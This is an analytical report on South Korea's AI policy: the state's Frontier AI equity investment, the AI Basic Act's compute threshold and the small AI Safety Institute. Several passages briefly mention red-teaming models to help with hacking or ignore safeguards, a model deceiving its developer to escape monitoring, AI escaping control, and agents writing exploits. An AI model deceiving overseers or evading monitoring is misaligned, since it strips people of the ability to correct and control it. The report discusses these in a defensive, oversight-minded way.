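The Frontier AI project would concentrate the money. Each team in the Independent Foundation Model project receives about 1,000 GPUs. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters on 2 October that he had asked companies and experts whether simply handing out more GPUs would close the gap. He said in an interview that they agreed Korea had to stop dividing its resources (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

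A training run that takes ten months on 1,000 chips would take about one month on 10,000 chips of the same kind, provided the engineers could keep them all in use. With the shorter run, a developer can try another idea sooner if the first fails, and is less likely to finish with a model that is already out of date.

Concentrating support is also risky, because the state might pick the wrong developer. The best-scoring Korean model in August came from Motif, which joined the state contest late as a replacement. If the ministry had given all its support to one developer in 2025, it would almost certainly have chosen a larger and better-known company.

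Ryu said the ministry had not decided which company would lead the project, how others would join, whether foreigners could invest, or whether to set up a special-purpose company, which would exist only for this project. He wanted start-ups to have a fair chance as well as large companies. By mid-October companies still could not tell what they would gain by taking part, as 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*.

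The ministry did publish a timetable:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Call for bids, once parliament has passed the budget |
| End of January 2027 | Third round of the older contest ends |
| Mid-February 2027 | Ministry names the contest's two finalists |
| February 2027 at the earliest | Ministry selects who receives the frontier investment |

Contest teams have to decide whether to bid for the frontier-model funding before they know whether they are finalists, and the ministry is considering some kind of preference for finalists. An expert who had helped judge the contest told 이 that the companies were bound to be confused.

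### Where the money comes from

The state would pay through a new Future Response Fund, which is meant to even out swings in tax revenue and finance long-term investment. The fund has five accounts, and the one for economic growth can make loans and buy shares as well as give grants. The government planned for the fund to take in 162.3 trillion won in 2027 and spend 45.4 trillion, according to *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조…'미래대응기금' 주요 사업은* (김, 2026). The frontier model would take about a tenth of that spending.

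Korea can afford the fund because its chipmakers' boom has brought in extra revenue. Park Hong-geun, the budget minister, told parliament on 8 October that he did not want to use up this money in a single year, as 손 (2026) reports in *박홍근 "반도체 호황 재원, 청년·성장동력에 투자"*. He planned to invest it in young people, new industries, the regions and education.

This gives Bae a reason, which his post doesn't mention, to worry about a global slowdown. Foreign AI companies buy a lot of Korean memory, the chipmakers pay tax on their profits, and that tax helps pay for a Korean competitor to those companies. If a slowdown reduced demand for memory, as Lee Seong-yeop feared, Korea would have less money to catch up. The fund reduces that risk because it can save revenue from good years.

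The government also expects private investors to roughly match its own contribution, which Ryu put at about 5 trillion won, so the total would be around 10 trillion. The investors' response will be a useful test of the plan, because if companies that know the industry won't risk their own money on equal terms, the state should ask why. The test would be less reliable if large Korean companies invested simply to stay on good terms with the government, as they might.

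### Equity instead of a grant

In the older contest, the state supports the teams without taking a share of their companies. This support is much like a grant, which the recipient must spend on the agreed purpose but does not have to repay. With equity, the state buys shares in a company, so it can usually vote on important decisions and gains or loses money as the company's value changes.

Suppose the state invests 4.7 trillion won in a new company for half of its shares, and private investors together invest the same amount for the other half. The table compares the state's direct financial result if it later sells its half with the result if it had given the same sum as a grant.

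| Value of the whole company (trillion won) | State's half | Result with equity | Result with a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | +5.3 | −4.7 |
| 9.4 | 4.7 | 0 | −4.7 |
| 2 | 1 | −3.7 | −4.7 |

The state can reinvest what it recovers. The ministry hopes the equity funding it is introducing elsewhere in the 2027 research budget will work the same way, in a cycle that *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026) describes as investing, recouping and reinvesting.

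The bottom row matters because an AI developer's assets lose value quickly. About 82% of the planned sum is for GPUs, which will be worth much less after Nvidia releases another generation or two. The model would lose value even faster, because the price of a given level of AI ability is falling so quickly. If a company fell behind, it might have little left for the state to sell.

Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists, according to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. That would have raised support from about 1,000 GPUs per company to more than 10,000, and he expected accusations that the state was pouring money into particular companies. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new, open competition and to invest through equity instead of giving a grant.

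The open competition does more to prevent favouritism than buying shares, because a ministry can still choose a favourite when it buys shares. Buying shares gives the public part of any profit, but it also makes the state part-owner of a company whose models it has to regulate. If a safety test delayed the company's product, the state would lose money too.

### What level the model should reach

On 2 October Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to match the richest American companies. He thought Korea could come close to the best Chinese open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar amount from investors. He said a model that good could solve many problems, and the ministry was asking experts what result would convince the public that the money had been well spent.

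Ryu described the aim as coming close, but *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (박, 2026) reports that the government aims to surpass the open models of two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

Even the stronger version is far below what Bae has described, and would not normally count as a frontier model. In September he spoke of AI close to AGI, and on 6 October he wrote that Korea should acquire the ability to lead AI development "looking ahead even to the possibility of superintelligence". On the October edition of the Intelligence Index, a Korean model level with the best Chinese open-weight models would have had 55% of the American leader's score, or 79% if it matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released.

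Bae and Ryu could both be right if Bae was describing a distant ambition and Ryu was describing what the first investment can buy. But Bae used that ambition to argue that Korea cannot slow down now. If the money buys a model about as good as one Korean companies can already download for free, the case for spending it rests on trust and control, which depend much less on speed.

For comparison, Meta planned to have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs by the end of 2024. In December of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

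| | GPUs | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | About 350,000 H100s | About $39 billion of capital investment in the year |
| DeepSeek V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | About $5.6 million for the final training run |
| Korea's Frontier AI project, 2027 | About 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs | About $3.5 billion from the state |

The sums cover different things, since Meta's includes data centres that also run its social networks, while DeepSeek's excludes the cost of its researchers, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Both companies have had two years to grow since then. A Vera Rubin GPU is much more powerful than an H100, but even if each were as powerful as ten H100s, Korea's 10,000 would equal 100,000 H100s, less than a third of Meta's planned total for 2024.

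Ryu's choice of target therefore looks sensible. Korea plans to invest too little to match the American leaders, but far more than was spent on computing for V3, which was among the best open models of its day. The state would invest more than 200 times what Motif spent on computing for the model that came close to the leading Chinese ones in August. That should give the developer enough chips, and the result would depend mainly on how well it used them.

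Data may be harder to get. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the trillion tokens in the Korean budget could only supplement a much larger collection. At 0.8 won a token, the ministry is presumably paying for material that developers cannot easily gather from the internet, such as specialist writing or industry records.

### The fate of the older project

The frontier plan unsettled the three teams still in the Independent Foundation Model project. The project's 95% target seemed to overlap with the new plan's aim, and people in the industry began to suspect that the government would quietly end the older project. The ministry had already rejected, on 11 September, Motif's objection to its elimination.

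Bae tried to end the rumours on 30 September with a post entitled "Korea's Dokpamo continues". He began by saying that the project would go on and that Korea should attempt frontier AI at the same time (정, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프런티어 AI에도 도전"*).

Two days later Ryu's briefing revived the doubts. He said the ministry would choose two finalists in February as planned, but was still considering whether to support them in 2027 as promised. He also described the older project as growing into two tracks, one for frontier development and one for spreading existing models through industry. Reporters kept asking what that meant, according to 이. That night the ministry issued a clarification saying that the finalists would receive the fourth round of support as originally planned and that Frontier AI was a separate, new project.

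Ryu traced the rethink to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry then consulted companies and experts until mid-June, and they told it that the competition had moved to another level and that the existing project was too small. Ryu called the result an evolution of the project and denied that the project had failed. He said the ministry had described the contest from the start as a game with a moving target.

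Changing the target is reasonable when the leading model changes every few months. But a company that has spent a year and a half competing for promised support needs to know that the government will keep its promise. Ryu acknowledged this and said that a government has to be able to justify changing its policy. For the third round, the ministry planned to have each team sign a statement that it had understood the evaluation rules, a sensible precaution after August's argument over the scoring.

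박 reports that Bae's post on the morning of 6 October, which gave the two projects separate purposes, linked both to national safety as well as the economy. Later that day, Bae told a parliamentary committee that the contest's third round aimed for a model close to the open models in use around the world. Ryu's target for the frontier project was a model close to the best of those, so the two projects still overlap in practice.

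### Park Jeong-ha's questions

The committee was conducting the National Assembly's annual audit of each ministry. Park Jeong-ha, of the conservative People Power Party, said the government had produced few results despite all its publicity. He added that some people were even talking of an "AI Daejang-dong", according to *"'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다""* (서 and 안, 2026). Daejang-dong was a property development in Seongnam in which a small group of private investors made enormous profits. President Lee was the city's mayor at the time and has denied any wrongdoing.

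Bae replied that the second evaluation had strengthened Korea's position as third in the world, and that many start-ups were taking part. He said the project had not "fallen from the sky", and that frontier AI would help with cybersecurity and previously unsolved problems.

Park then asked who had decided to invest 4.6 trillion won, where and how, and demanded the meeting records. Bae answered that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the budget authorities and the president's office. He said that the work was still at the "ideation stage" and that officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings. *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"* (서, 2026) reports that Bae would have to consult those offices before releasing any documents.

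That was a weak answer. The cabinet had approved the sum five weeks earlier, and the ministry hoped to invite bids in December. Early brainstorming may not need minutes, but by that stage officials should be able to show how they arrived at the price, even if other details are missing.

At a second hearing on 23 October, Park said the whole project would total 16 trillion won, with 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. He argued that a company with so much capital could become a monopoly that benefited a particular group, and that the government might pressure businesses into investing. He also complained that the ministry had not handed over even the internal document that first proposed the project. The ministry was also withholding the draft budget it had reportedly sent to the budget authorities on 29 May.

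Bae denied that the president had ordered the project and said he had not directly heard the president's reaction to it. He said the ministry had handed over every official record, but some discussions had not been recorded. The budget authorities objected to releasing the draft because no ministry had given parliament one before, but Park's staff could come and read it. Bae also told the committee that the decision on a special-purpose company was still open.

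By Ryu's account, the consultation lasted until mid-June, about two weeks after the draft was submitted, so the draft could show how much the consultation changed. The timing does not prove that Bae had made up his mind before hearing from the experts, because ministries revise their requests over the summer.

Park offered no evidence that the ministry had favoured anyone, and the ministry had not yet chosen a company. But Bae used to run LG AI Research, one of the three teams left in the contest and a possible bidder for the frontier-model funding. If LG won, complete records of how the ministry designed the competition would be Bae's best defence against a charge of favouritism.

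### The vote in December

The fund was the hardest part of the budget to agree on. In August, members of both main parties had asked for stronger parliamentary control over it, as 박 (2026) reports in *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 "국회 통제 필요"*. The People Power Party feared that it would become the government's pocket money. Others questioned its priorities. According to *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다* (임 and 이, 2026), the fund would spend more than 7 trillion won on cash benefits and other direct support, such as a child allowance and a youth savings scheme, which was 1.6 trillion won more than it would spend on AI.

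The parties reached a compromise on 2 December, the legal deadline. They kept the fund but cut its 2027 spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won. They also agreed that the government could change up to 20% of the fund's plan without a vote, down from 30%, and could use spare money to repay public debt. That night the National Assembly passed a total budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions, according to *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026).

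Bae's ministry received 29.73 trillion won, slightly more than it had requested, including 9.4 trillion for AI (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The plan still includes the 4.6 trillion won for starting work on a top-level model, so the 6.4 trillion won cut to the fund evidently came from other programmes.

The fund's legal status is less clear than the budget's. 조 describes an agreement to create the fund, but does not report a separate vote on the law that would establish it and allow it to buy shares. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that the committee had in effect stopped examining that bill. He said negotiators had moved unresolved items to a smaller group that keeps no transcript, and that the leaders of the two big parties had settled the rest in private. Park Jeong-ha, whose party was one of those two, had earlier made much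 the same complaint about the ministry's planning.

Korean companies and researchers were soon arguing over how to spend the money. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) reports proposals from Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University. Ko wanted the government to become the first customer of Korean AI companies, because start-ups with good technology but no sales record struggle to find buyers. He also asked the ministry to publish its GPU allocation rules early and to reserve some GPUs for small companies and universities. His first proposal is relevant to Bae's worry about Chinese models in Korean workplaces, because a Korean model that only matches them will not replace them unless users have a reason to switch.

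Kim Kee-eung, a KAIST professor who heads a national AI research centre, worried that the rush to catch up would leave too little for basic research and young scientists. Korea could then spend its money reproducing methods that the leaders are about to abandon.

Ryu had promised to invite bids as soon as parliament approved the budget. The day after the vote, Kim described the frontier model as work for the coming year and mentioned no call for bids. Even if the ministry keeps to its timetable, it will choose a recipient ten months after the announcement of Mythos Preview prompted its rethink. The state-owned Korea Development Bank also has to review the investment. If the leading models' time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured, it will grow almost sevenfold in those ten months. Parliament and the bank have good reasons to take their time over a sum this large, but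 the delay shows that a country can fall far behind without anyone asking it to slow down for safety.

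## What safeguards does Korea have to match the speed?

Korea's main safeguard when Bae called for working brakes on AI was the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. The Act also applies to foreign companies that serve the Korean market, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Most of it promotes the industry. The Ministry of Science and ICT's list of articles (2026) has 17 on developing AI technology and business and ten on ethics and trust, six of which deal with companies' duties.

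### What the Act requires

The Act and its enforcement decree, which fills in the details, set different duties for three kinds of AI. One system can belong to more than one kind.

| Kind of AI | What puts a system in this group | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | It produces text, sound, images or video | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and label the output |
| High-impact | It works in a listed field and could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks, protect users and assess the effect on basic rights |
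| High-performance | Its training took at least 10^26 operations, it uses cutting-edge technology, and it could do grave and widespread harm | Find and reduce risks from development to use, prepare for accidents, and report to the minister |

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law, lists ten high-impact fields, including energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear safety, transport, decisions on loans and jobs, and the assessment of schoolchildren. But according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the high-impact category covers only fully automated systems, and the government held that no domestic service yet belonged to it. On that reading, software that rejects a loan application by itself would count, but software that advises a bank clerk to reject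 it might not, even if the clerk nearly always agrees.

The day after Bae's post, Seoul Shinmun reported that the government was revising its guideline to make the high-impact criteria more specific.

If a company breaks its safety duties, the ministry can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) only if it ignores the order, according to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros, about 2,000 times as much. A suspension would hurt a large company far more than the fine, but a company that ignored the suspension would face the same fine. Bad publicity and the loss of government contracts would probably deter a company more.

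The ministry is not yet imposing even these fines. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that it promised a grace period of at least a year, which runs until at least late January 2027. Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* describes an exception for serious cases, such as fatal accidents or human rights violations. Companies had reason to ask for time, since 98% of the 101 Korean AI start-ups surveyed in December 2025 said they did not feel ready to comply. A grace period is a sensible way to introduce a complicated law, but Bae was asking for a working brake while the government was holding back most of the penalties.

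### Does any Korean model reach the computing threshold?

The threshold of 10^26 is a total, counted over the whole of a model's training. The ministry's draft guidelines let a company estimate the total from theory, from statistics or from hardware logs, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

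operations = number of chips × top speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × training time in seconds

Suppose a B200 can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and a Vera Rubin GPU can do 4 × 10^15, both at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose also that every chip runs day and night at 40% of its top speed.

| Chips | Operations in 180 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
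| 768 B200s (one contest team, second round) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.6 years |
| 1,000 B200s (one contest team, third round) | 1.4 × 10^25 | 3.5 years |
| 10,000 B200s | 1.4 × 10^26 | 129 days |
| 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs (Frontier AI project) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 72 days |

The models that Korean teams entered in August therefore almost certainly fell below the threshold. SK Telecom and LG may have added chips of their own, but to pass it in six months a team would have needed about nine times as many as the state provided. Lower-precision arithmetic can double the speed or more, but a team with only the state's chips would still be well below the threshold after six months.

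The theoretical method gives a similar answer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If LG's model had used all 750 billion of its parameters for every token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek V3, the total would be 6 × (7.5 × 10^11) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. Models this large usually use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the real figure is probably several times lower.

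A model trained on the 10,000 new GPUs would cross the threshold in about ten weeks, or in just over four months if the chips were no faster than B200s. If the ministry chooses a developer in February 2027 and the chips arrive soon afterwards, Korea could have its first model above the threshold before the end of that year.

The extra duties would apply only if that model also met the other two conditions. Vice Minister Ryu is aiming for a model close to the best Chinese open-weight ones, and its developer could argue that a model is not cutting-edge if it only matches one that anyone can download. The ministry would then have to rule on that argument from a company in which the state had just bought shares.

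The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. By the estimates above, the contest teams' models were close to the EU threshold in August. Korean developers are below Korea's threshold for now, while the leading American models are very likely above it, so the extra duties fall mainly on foreign companies.

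### What the threshold misses

Computing is a convenient test because a developer can calculate the total before anyone has studied the finished model, but it is a poor measure of danger. Alibaba's small Qwen 3.8 outscored every Korean model in August. If Alibaba trained its 27 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, the theoretical method gives about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the threshold. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends dropping the computing threshold and having the Korean AI Safety Institute test AI already in use.

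Choi Dae-sun's criticism at the October seminar was broader. 서 reports that he thought neither of the Act's two stricter categories was enough for frontier models. A programming agent trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would be below the threshold, and programming is not one of the listed fields. Its developer would have to provide little more than a label, even if the agent were very good at breaking into computers.

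김 describes the law more favourably, as weighing computing, technology and likely harm together. But a model has to meet all three conditions, so each added condition can only reduce the number of models the law covers. The ministry could use the computing threshold to decide which models to test, then set the duties according to the results. This would keep the convenience of the threshold without relying on it to measure danger. The ministry would also need a way to identify smaller models with dangerous capabilities.

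The ministry published a draft notice on the high-performance duties in August. BSA (2026), a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to how it counts computing. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, would count towards the total, and a company whose "substantial" changes pushed a model past the threshold would take on all the duties. For example, if a foreign developer trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and a Korean company added 0.6 × 10^25, the Korean company would have to assess risks from the original training, which it cannot inspect. The developer, who could inspect it, would have no duties. BSA is right that this puts the duties on the wrong company. It proposes making each company responsible for the risks it creates, but the original developer in this example would still be under the threshold, so nobody would have to assess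 the original training.

The draft sets strict deadlines for reporting accidents. A company would have to tell the ministry within 24 hours of learning of an accident, describe its first response within seven days of that report, and explain the causes and outcome within 15. New York's law allows 72 hours, and California's allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. BSA wants more time, and wants the ministry to define accidents by concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage.

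Such a definition would reduce trivial reports, but it could also exclude important warnings like the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage. According to BSA's own summary, California's law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. The Korean draft covers harm that has occurred and has no such provision.

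BSA also asked the ministry to postpone the notice until a working group on reforming the Act had finished. The ministry set up that group in March 2026, two months after the Act took effect. BSA expects the group to consider whether computing is still the right standard and which companies should bear the duties.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

Whatever the final rules are, someone has to be able to test the models, and that is the job of the Korean AI Safety Institute. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body. Its evaluators try to make a model help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information or ignore its safeguards.

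Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, says that it has just over 20 permanent staff, while the UK has about 200 people working on evaluation alone. The comparison slightly overstates the British figure, since about 200 is the UK institute's entire staff and a little over 100 of them are technical. It also overstates Korea's testing capacity. Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament from the governing Democratic Party, obtained figures showing that the evaluation office had seven people, one of whom worked on law and standards. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, gives his office's comparison with other countries:

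| Country | Staff in September 2026 | Planned staff | Budget (billion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | Not given | 8.9 |
| United States | 34 | 80 | About 23 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 this year, 200 in the long run | More than 80 |
| United Kingdom | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | Not given | About 122 |

The Korean institute had five GPU servers, two of them rented. Lee Jeong-heon's office said these were too few to test models with trillions of parameters properly. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills a terabyte of memory. A common type of server has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes, so one copy of the model would need two of them. Evaluators also need to run a model many times, because an attack that fails once may work on the hundredth attempt.

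In its first two years the institute assessed the safety of the models in the state contest and helped check AI that Kakao and the National Assembly were about to use. It also worked with a research body in Singapore to study the safety of agents. In October it held its first joint technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart. About 30 people took part, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026).

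Outsiders have had little chance to judge the quality of the institute's tests. It kept the results closed from its founding until June 2026, when it decided to publish them step by step, 이 reports. Its American equivalent published an evaluation of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, which covered the model's ability to assist cyberattacks. Publication would be particularly useful in Korea, where the same ministry funds the models and oversees their testers.

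The institute was also preparing a guideline for developers and an evaluation platform, both due by the end of 2026. In an interview on 19 November, Kim Myung-joo did not report either as finished. He said he had asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, where companies could try out risky AI without endangering other systems. He also hopes to open a website early in 2027 where people can report harm from AI.

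The sealed facility would also make it safer to test agents. Choi's experiment showed that testing a model alone can miss an agent's abilities. A model on its own might describe a flaw in a program, while an agent can search for the flaw, write code to exploit it, see why the code failed and try again. Choi therefore wanted evaluators to test the whole system. He also asked for controls on misuse and for ways to block an agent's actions and trace accidents, according to 김.

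Kim Myung-joo agrees. He says evaluators have to watch an agent from start to finish in a simulated environment, which takes more time and computing than asking it set questions. With six evaluators, his institute cannot test many products this way, and he expects specialised private companies to do much of the testing. He also thinks people should approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and that a second AI should monitor the first.

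The institute's greatest weakness may be its lack of access. Kim Myung-joo said that developers do not invite the institute to test a model just because it wants to, and that Korea would have to obtain access through diplomacy and law. The institute also cannot license or stop a release. It gives its findings to companies and the government, which decide. The first step of Amodei's plan, permanent access for outside evaluators, is close to what Kim Myung-joo is asking for. The institute could therefore gain from the plan, though his minister responded to it mainly by refusing to slow down.

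### The harms Bae named

Korea is better prepared for the four harms in Bae's post, though not equally for all of them.

Korea's laws are strongest on *deepfakes*. Lee describes a ban on election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and prison sentences of up to five years for making sexual deepfakes intending to distribute them. A 2024 law also made it a crime to view sexual deepfakes. The AI Basic Act adds little for victims, because it requires a label on the image but does not ban it.

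서 reports that the 2027 budget addresses *cyberattacks* by funding security-focused AI models and research on detecting AI-assisted hacking and defending against it automatically. These tools may reduce the damage from attacks, but they don't test whether a Korean model could carry one out.

양승엽 (2025) explains in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that Korea's personal information law gives people the right to be informed and to consent when AI processes their data. Those rights predate Bae's post and apply whether or not a system counts as high-impact.

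Measures against *job losses* are the weakest. The law firm Shin & Kim describes a decree, drafted to take effect in July 2026, that added job seekers and women returning from career breaks to the "AI-vulnerable" groups whose views the government must consider when it makes policy. The decree gives these groups a say in policy but doesn't provide them with income or jobs. University AI courses may help some workers retrain. Of the four harms, job losses are also the most likely to grow directly with the speed of adoption that Bae wants.

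### Are the safeguards keeping pace?

The ministry's AI budget rises by 84.3% in 2027, from about 5.1 trillion won to 9.4 trillion. The Safety Institute's 8.9 billion won for 2026 was about 0.17% of that year's total. That amount would buy 23 of the new GPUs at the price the ministry has budgeted. The institute would need about 16.4 billion won in 2027 to keep the same share.

Seo's account of the budget gives no figure for the institute, so its growth rate is unknown. The 8.9 billion also leaves out other safety spending, such as the security research and companies' testing of their own models, so a fair total would be higher, perhaps many times higher.

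Staff numbers are a better guide to the capacity for independent testing, and they suggest that Korea is falling behind. This year, the United States plans to more than double its number of evaluators, and Japan plans to almost double its number. The Korean institute would have to grow from six evaluators to about eleven to match the 84.3% increase in the AI budget. The number of state-funded GPUs available to a single developer is due to rise tenfold. Six evaluators would be few even for the models Korea already has, although their number does not have to grow as fast as the number of chips, since one team can test a large model as well as a small one.

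The government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028 organises ministries' work under twelve strategic fields, which range from computing infrastructure to culture and defence. None of them has safety in its name, though safety may still appear among the plan's 99 detailed tasks.

On this evidence, Korea's safeguards are not keeping pace with its development plans. The gap matters less now than it will in 2027, because current Korean models are too weak to pose the worst dangers. But new evaluators need time to learn the work, so the institute would have to start hiring before the frontier model exists.

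According to 김, the ministry still aims to advance technology and safeguards together. Since Bae's post, the ministry and the institute have recruited 80 members of the public to report errors and risks, which the institute will check and pass on to companies. This is a cheap way to learn about everyday failures, but volunteers are unlikely to discover whether an unreleased model can escape control.

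Lee Jeong-heon has proposed a more substantial change, in which parliament would amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring, independently of ETRI. Independence would matter more once the state owned part of a frontier developer, because the institute could publish a damaging result without depending for its budget on officials who wanted the investment to succeed.

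### Testing other countries' models

Kim Myung-joo has a larger ambition for the institute. On 23 September he said Korea was willing to evaluate American and Chinese models if the two countries ever needed a third to do it. The two governments had begun to discuss AI safety before a summit, and Washington had proposed that they notify each other of serious AI accidents. Neither is likely to let the other inspect its best systems, so an agreement on limits would need an inspector both could accept. Kim thought a system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which international inspectors check nuclear sites, might eventually emerge for AI.

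He called the idea a hope and said Korea would first need frontier technology and the skill to evaluate it. Korea's more immediate plan is to join other countries' institutes in shared tests. In August he told the British officials who coordinate an international evaluation network that Korea would take an active part if the institutes worked together. Two days before he spoke to Kim, OpenAI proposed using that network to share results and agree on common standards.

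Park Ji-hwan of ThinkforBL suggested another way for Korea to gain influence. He said that doctors needed long clinical experience to settle on the blood pressure at which to start treatment, and that AI standards will need the same kind of evidence. Korea could try out international standards in its factories and public services and report which ones work. This would suit Korea, which is stronger in industry than in frontier models, and would not require access to anyone's secret model weights.

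The UK's example casts doubt on whether an evaluator needs a national frontier model. Kim Myung-joo himself considers the UK the world leader in evaluation, and the British government has not built a frontier model. Google DeepMind is based in London, which probably helps with recruitment, but it belongs to an American company. The UK institute has advanced through its staff, funding, experience since 2023 and priority access to £1.5 billion worth of national computing. Its annual budget of about 122 billion won is 2.6% of what Korea plans to invest in its frontier model.

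Korea would find it harder to persuade both sides that it was neutral. It is a military ally of the United States, so China might not trust its inspectors with a model's weights. American companies might object because the Korean state would be asking to examine their most valuable models while owning shares in a competitor.

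## Who agrees with the minister, and who does not?

On 1 October 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar in Seoul on the call to slow AI development. None of the speakers that reporters quoted wanted Korea to slow down. Most of Bae's critics elsewhere in Korea do not ask for a slowdown either, but they object to other parts of the policy, especially the race to build a general-purpose model and how few people have a say in it.

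### The seminar of 1 October

The committee includes ministers and private experts and has some power over what ministries do. At his first press conference as its standing vice chair, on 31 August, Ha Jung-woo said that the government now assessed ministries partly on their AI work and that the committee gave its opinion on their AI budgets. *하정우 "프론티어 AI, 우리 스스로 만들어야"* (최 and 안, 2026) gives his answers in full. If the assessments of ministries counted safety work as well as new models, they could give some force to speed responsibility.

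About 70 people attended the seminar, 김 reports. They came from the committee, the science ministry, the Personal Information Protection Commission, the Korean AI Safety Institute, the internet security agency KISA and state policy research institutes, among other bodies. Three of the six panelists worked for AI companies: Kim Sung-hoon of Upstage, Kim Dong-hwan of 42Maru and Lee Han-ul, vice president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence. The others were Lee Won-tae, who chairs the committee's security panel, Choi Dae-sun of Soongsil University and Kim Myung-joo, the director of the Safety Institute.

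No union or civic organisation had a seat on the panel, and 김 names none in his incomplete list of audience members. Nobody quoted in the reports defends the pacing proposal, which was the subject of the seminar. The panel's agreement is therefore weak evidence of how widely Koreans share Bae's view.

Ha concluded that Korea had to acquire frontier AI and the ability to keep it safe at the same time. He accepted that the risks had grown, but his main concern was influence. According to *하정우 부위원장 "AI 속도 늦추기보다 개발·평가 역량 함께 키워야"* (김, 2026), he said Korea should be able to take the lead in speaking about safety and regulation. To do that, he said, "we have to be able to build well" and have the power to influence others.

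Bae was worried about industry, the economy and security, while Ha was worried that Korea would have no say in the rules. Unlike Bae's post, Ha's argument gives Korea a reason to want international rules. Countries with strong models will plausibly have more to bargain with, although the UK has become influential in evaluation without a national frontier model.

The speakers disagreed more about safeguards than about speed. 서 reported that Kim Sung-hoon wanted Korea to acquire self-improving AI first and consider safeguards and pacing afterwards. In 김's first report of the day, Kim wanted Korea to add safeguards while it acquired the technology. 김 later quoted Kim as saying "safely but very fast", which fits either version. The order matters because Lee Won-tae, on the same panel, asked for verification to grow faster than the risk. A company that built self-improving AI before its safeguards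 would not meet that condition when the danger was greatest.

Lee Han-ul said that models made in Korea should go through independent evaluation too. He added that companies needed enough staff and suitable working arrangements to use proven security technology. His own company could gain from such a policy, but the advice is sound, since requiring tests achieves little if a company has nobody who can act on the results.

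Kim Myung-joo said that the heads of nine countries' AI safety institutes would meet the following week to discuss standards for advanced AI, verification and responses to accidents. Korea could use the meeting to help with the common standards that Amodei asked for in his second step, without slowing AI development.

### Free research, restricted use

Kim interviewed people in industry and universities the day after Bae's post, and they also wanted research to continue. They would limit release and use instead, and make the limits stricter as an AI system gains more authority to act.

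SK Telecom is preparing an agent for the government's "AI for Everyone" service that can book hospital appointments. If the agent could also tell users which clinics are open and pay their bills, it might answer questions freely but need approval before paying, since a wrong payment costs money while a wrong answer about opening hours wastes a journey. Kim Ji-hoon, who runs the company's AI business, said that tasks involving money or personal data needed consent and safeguards. The company had also set up a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

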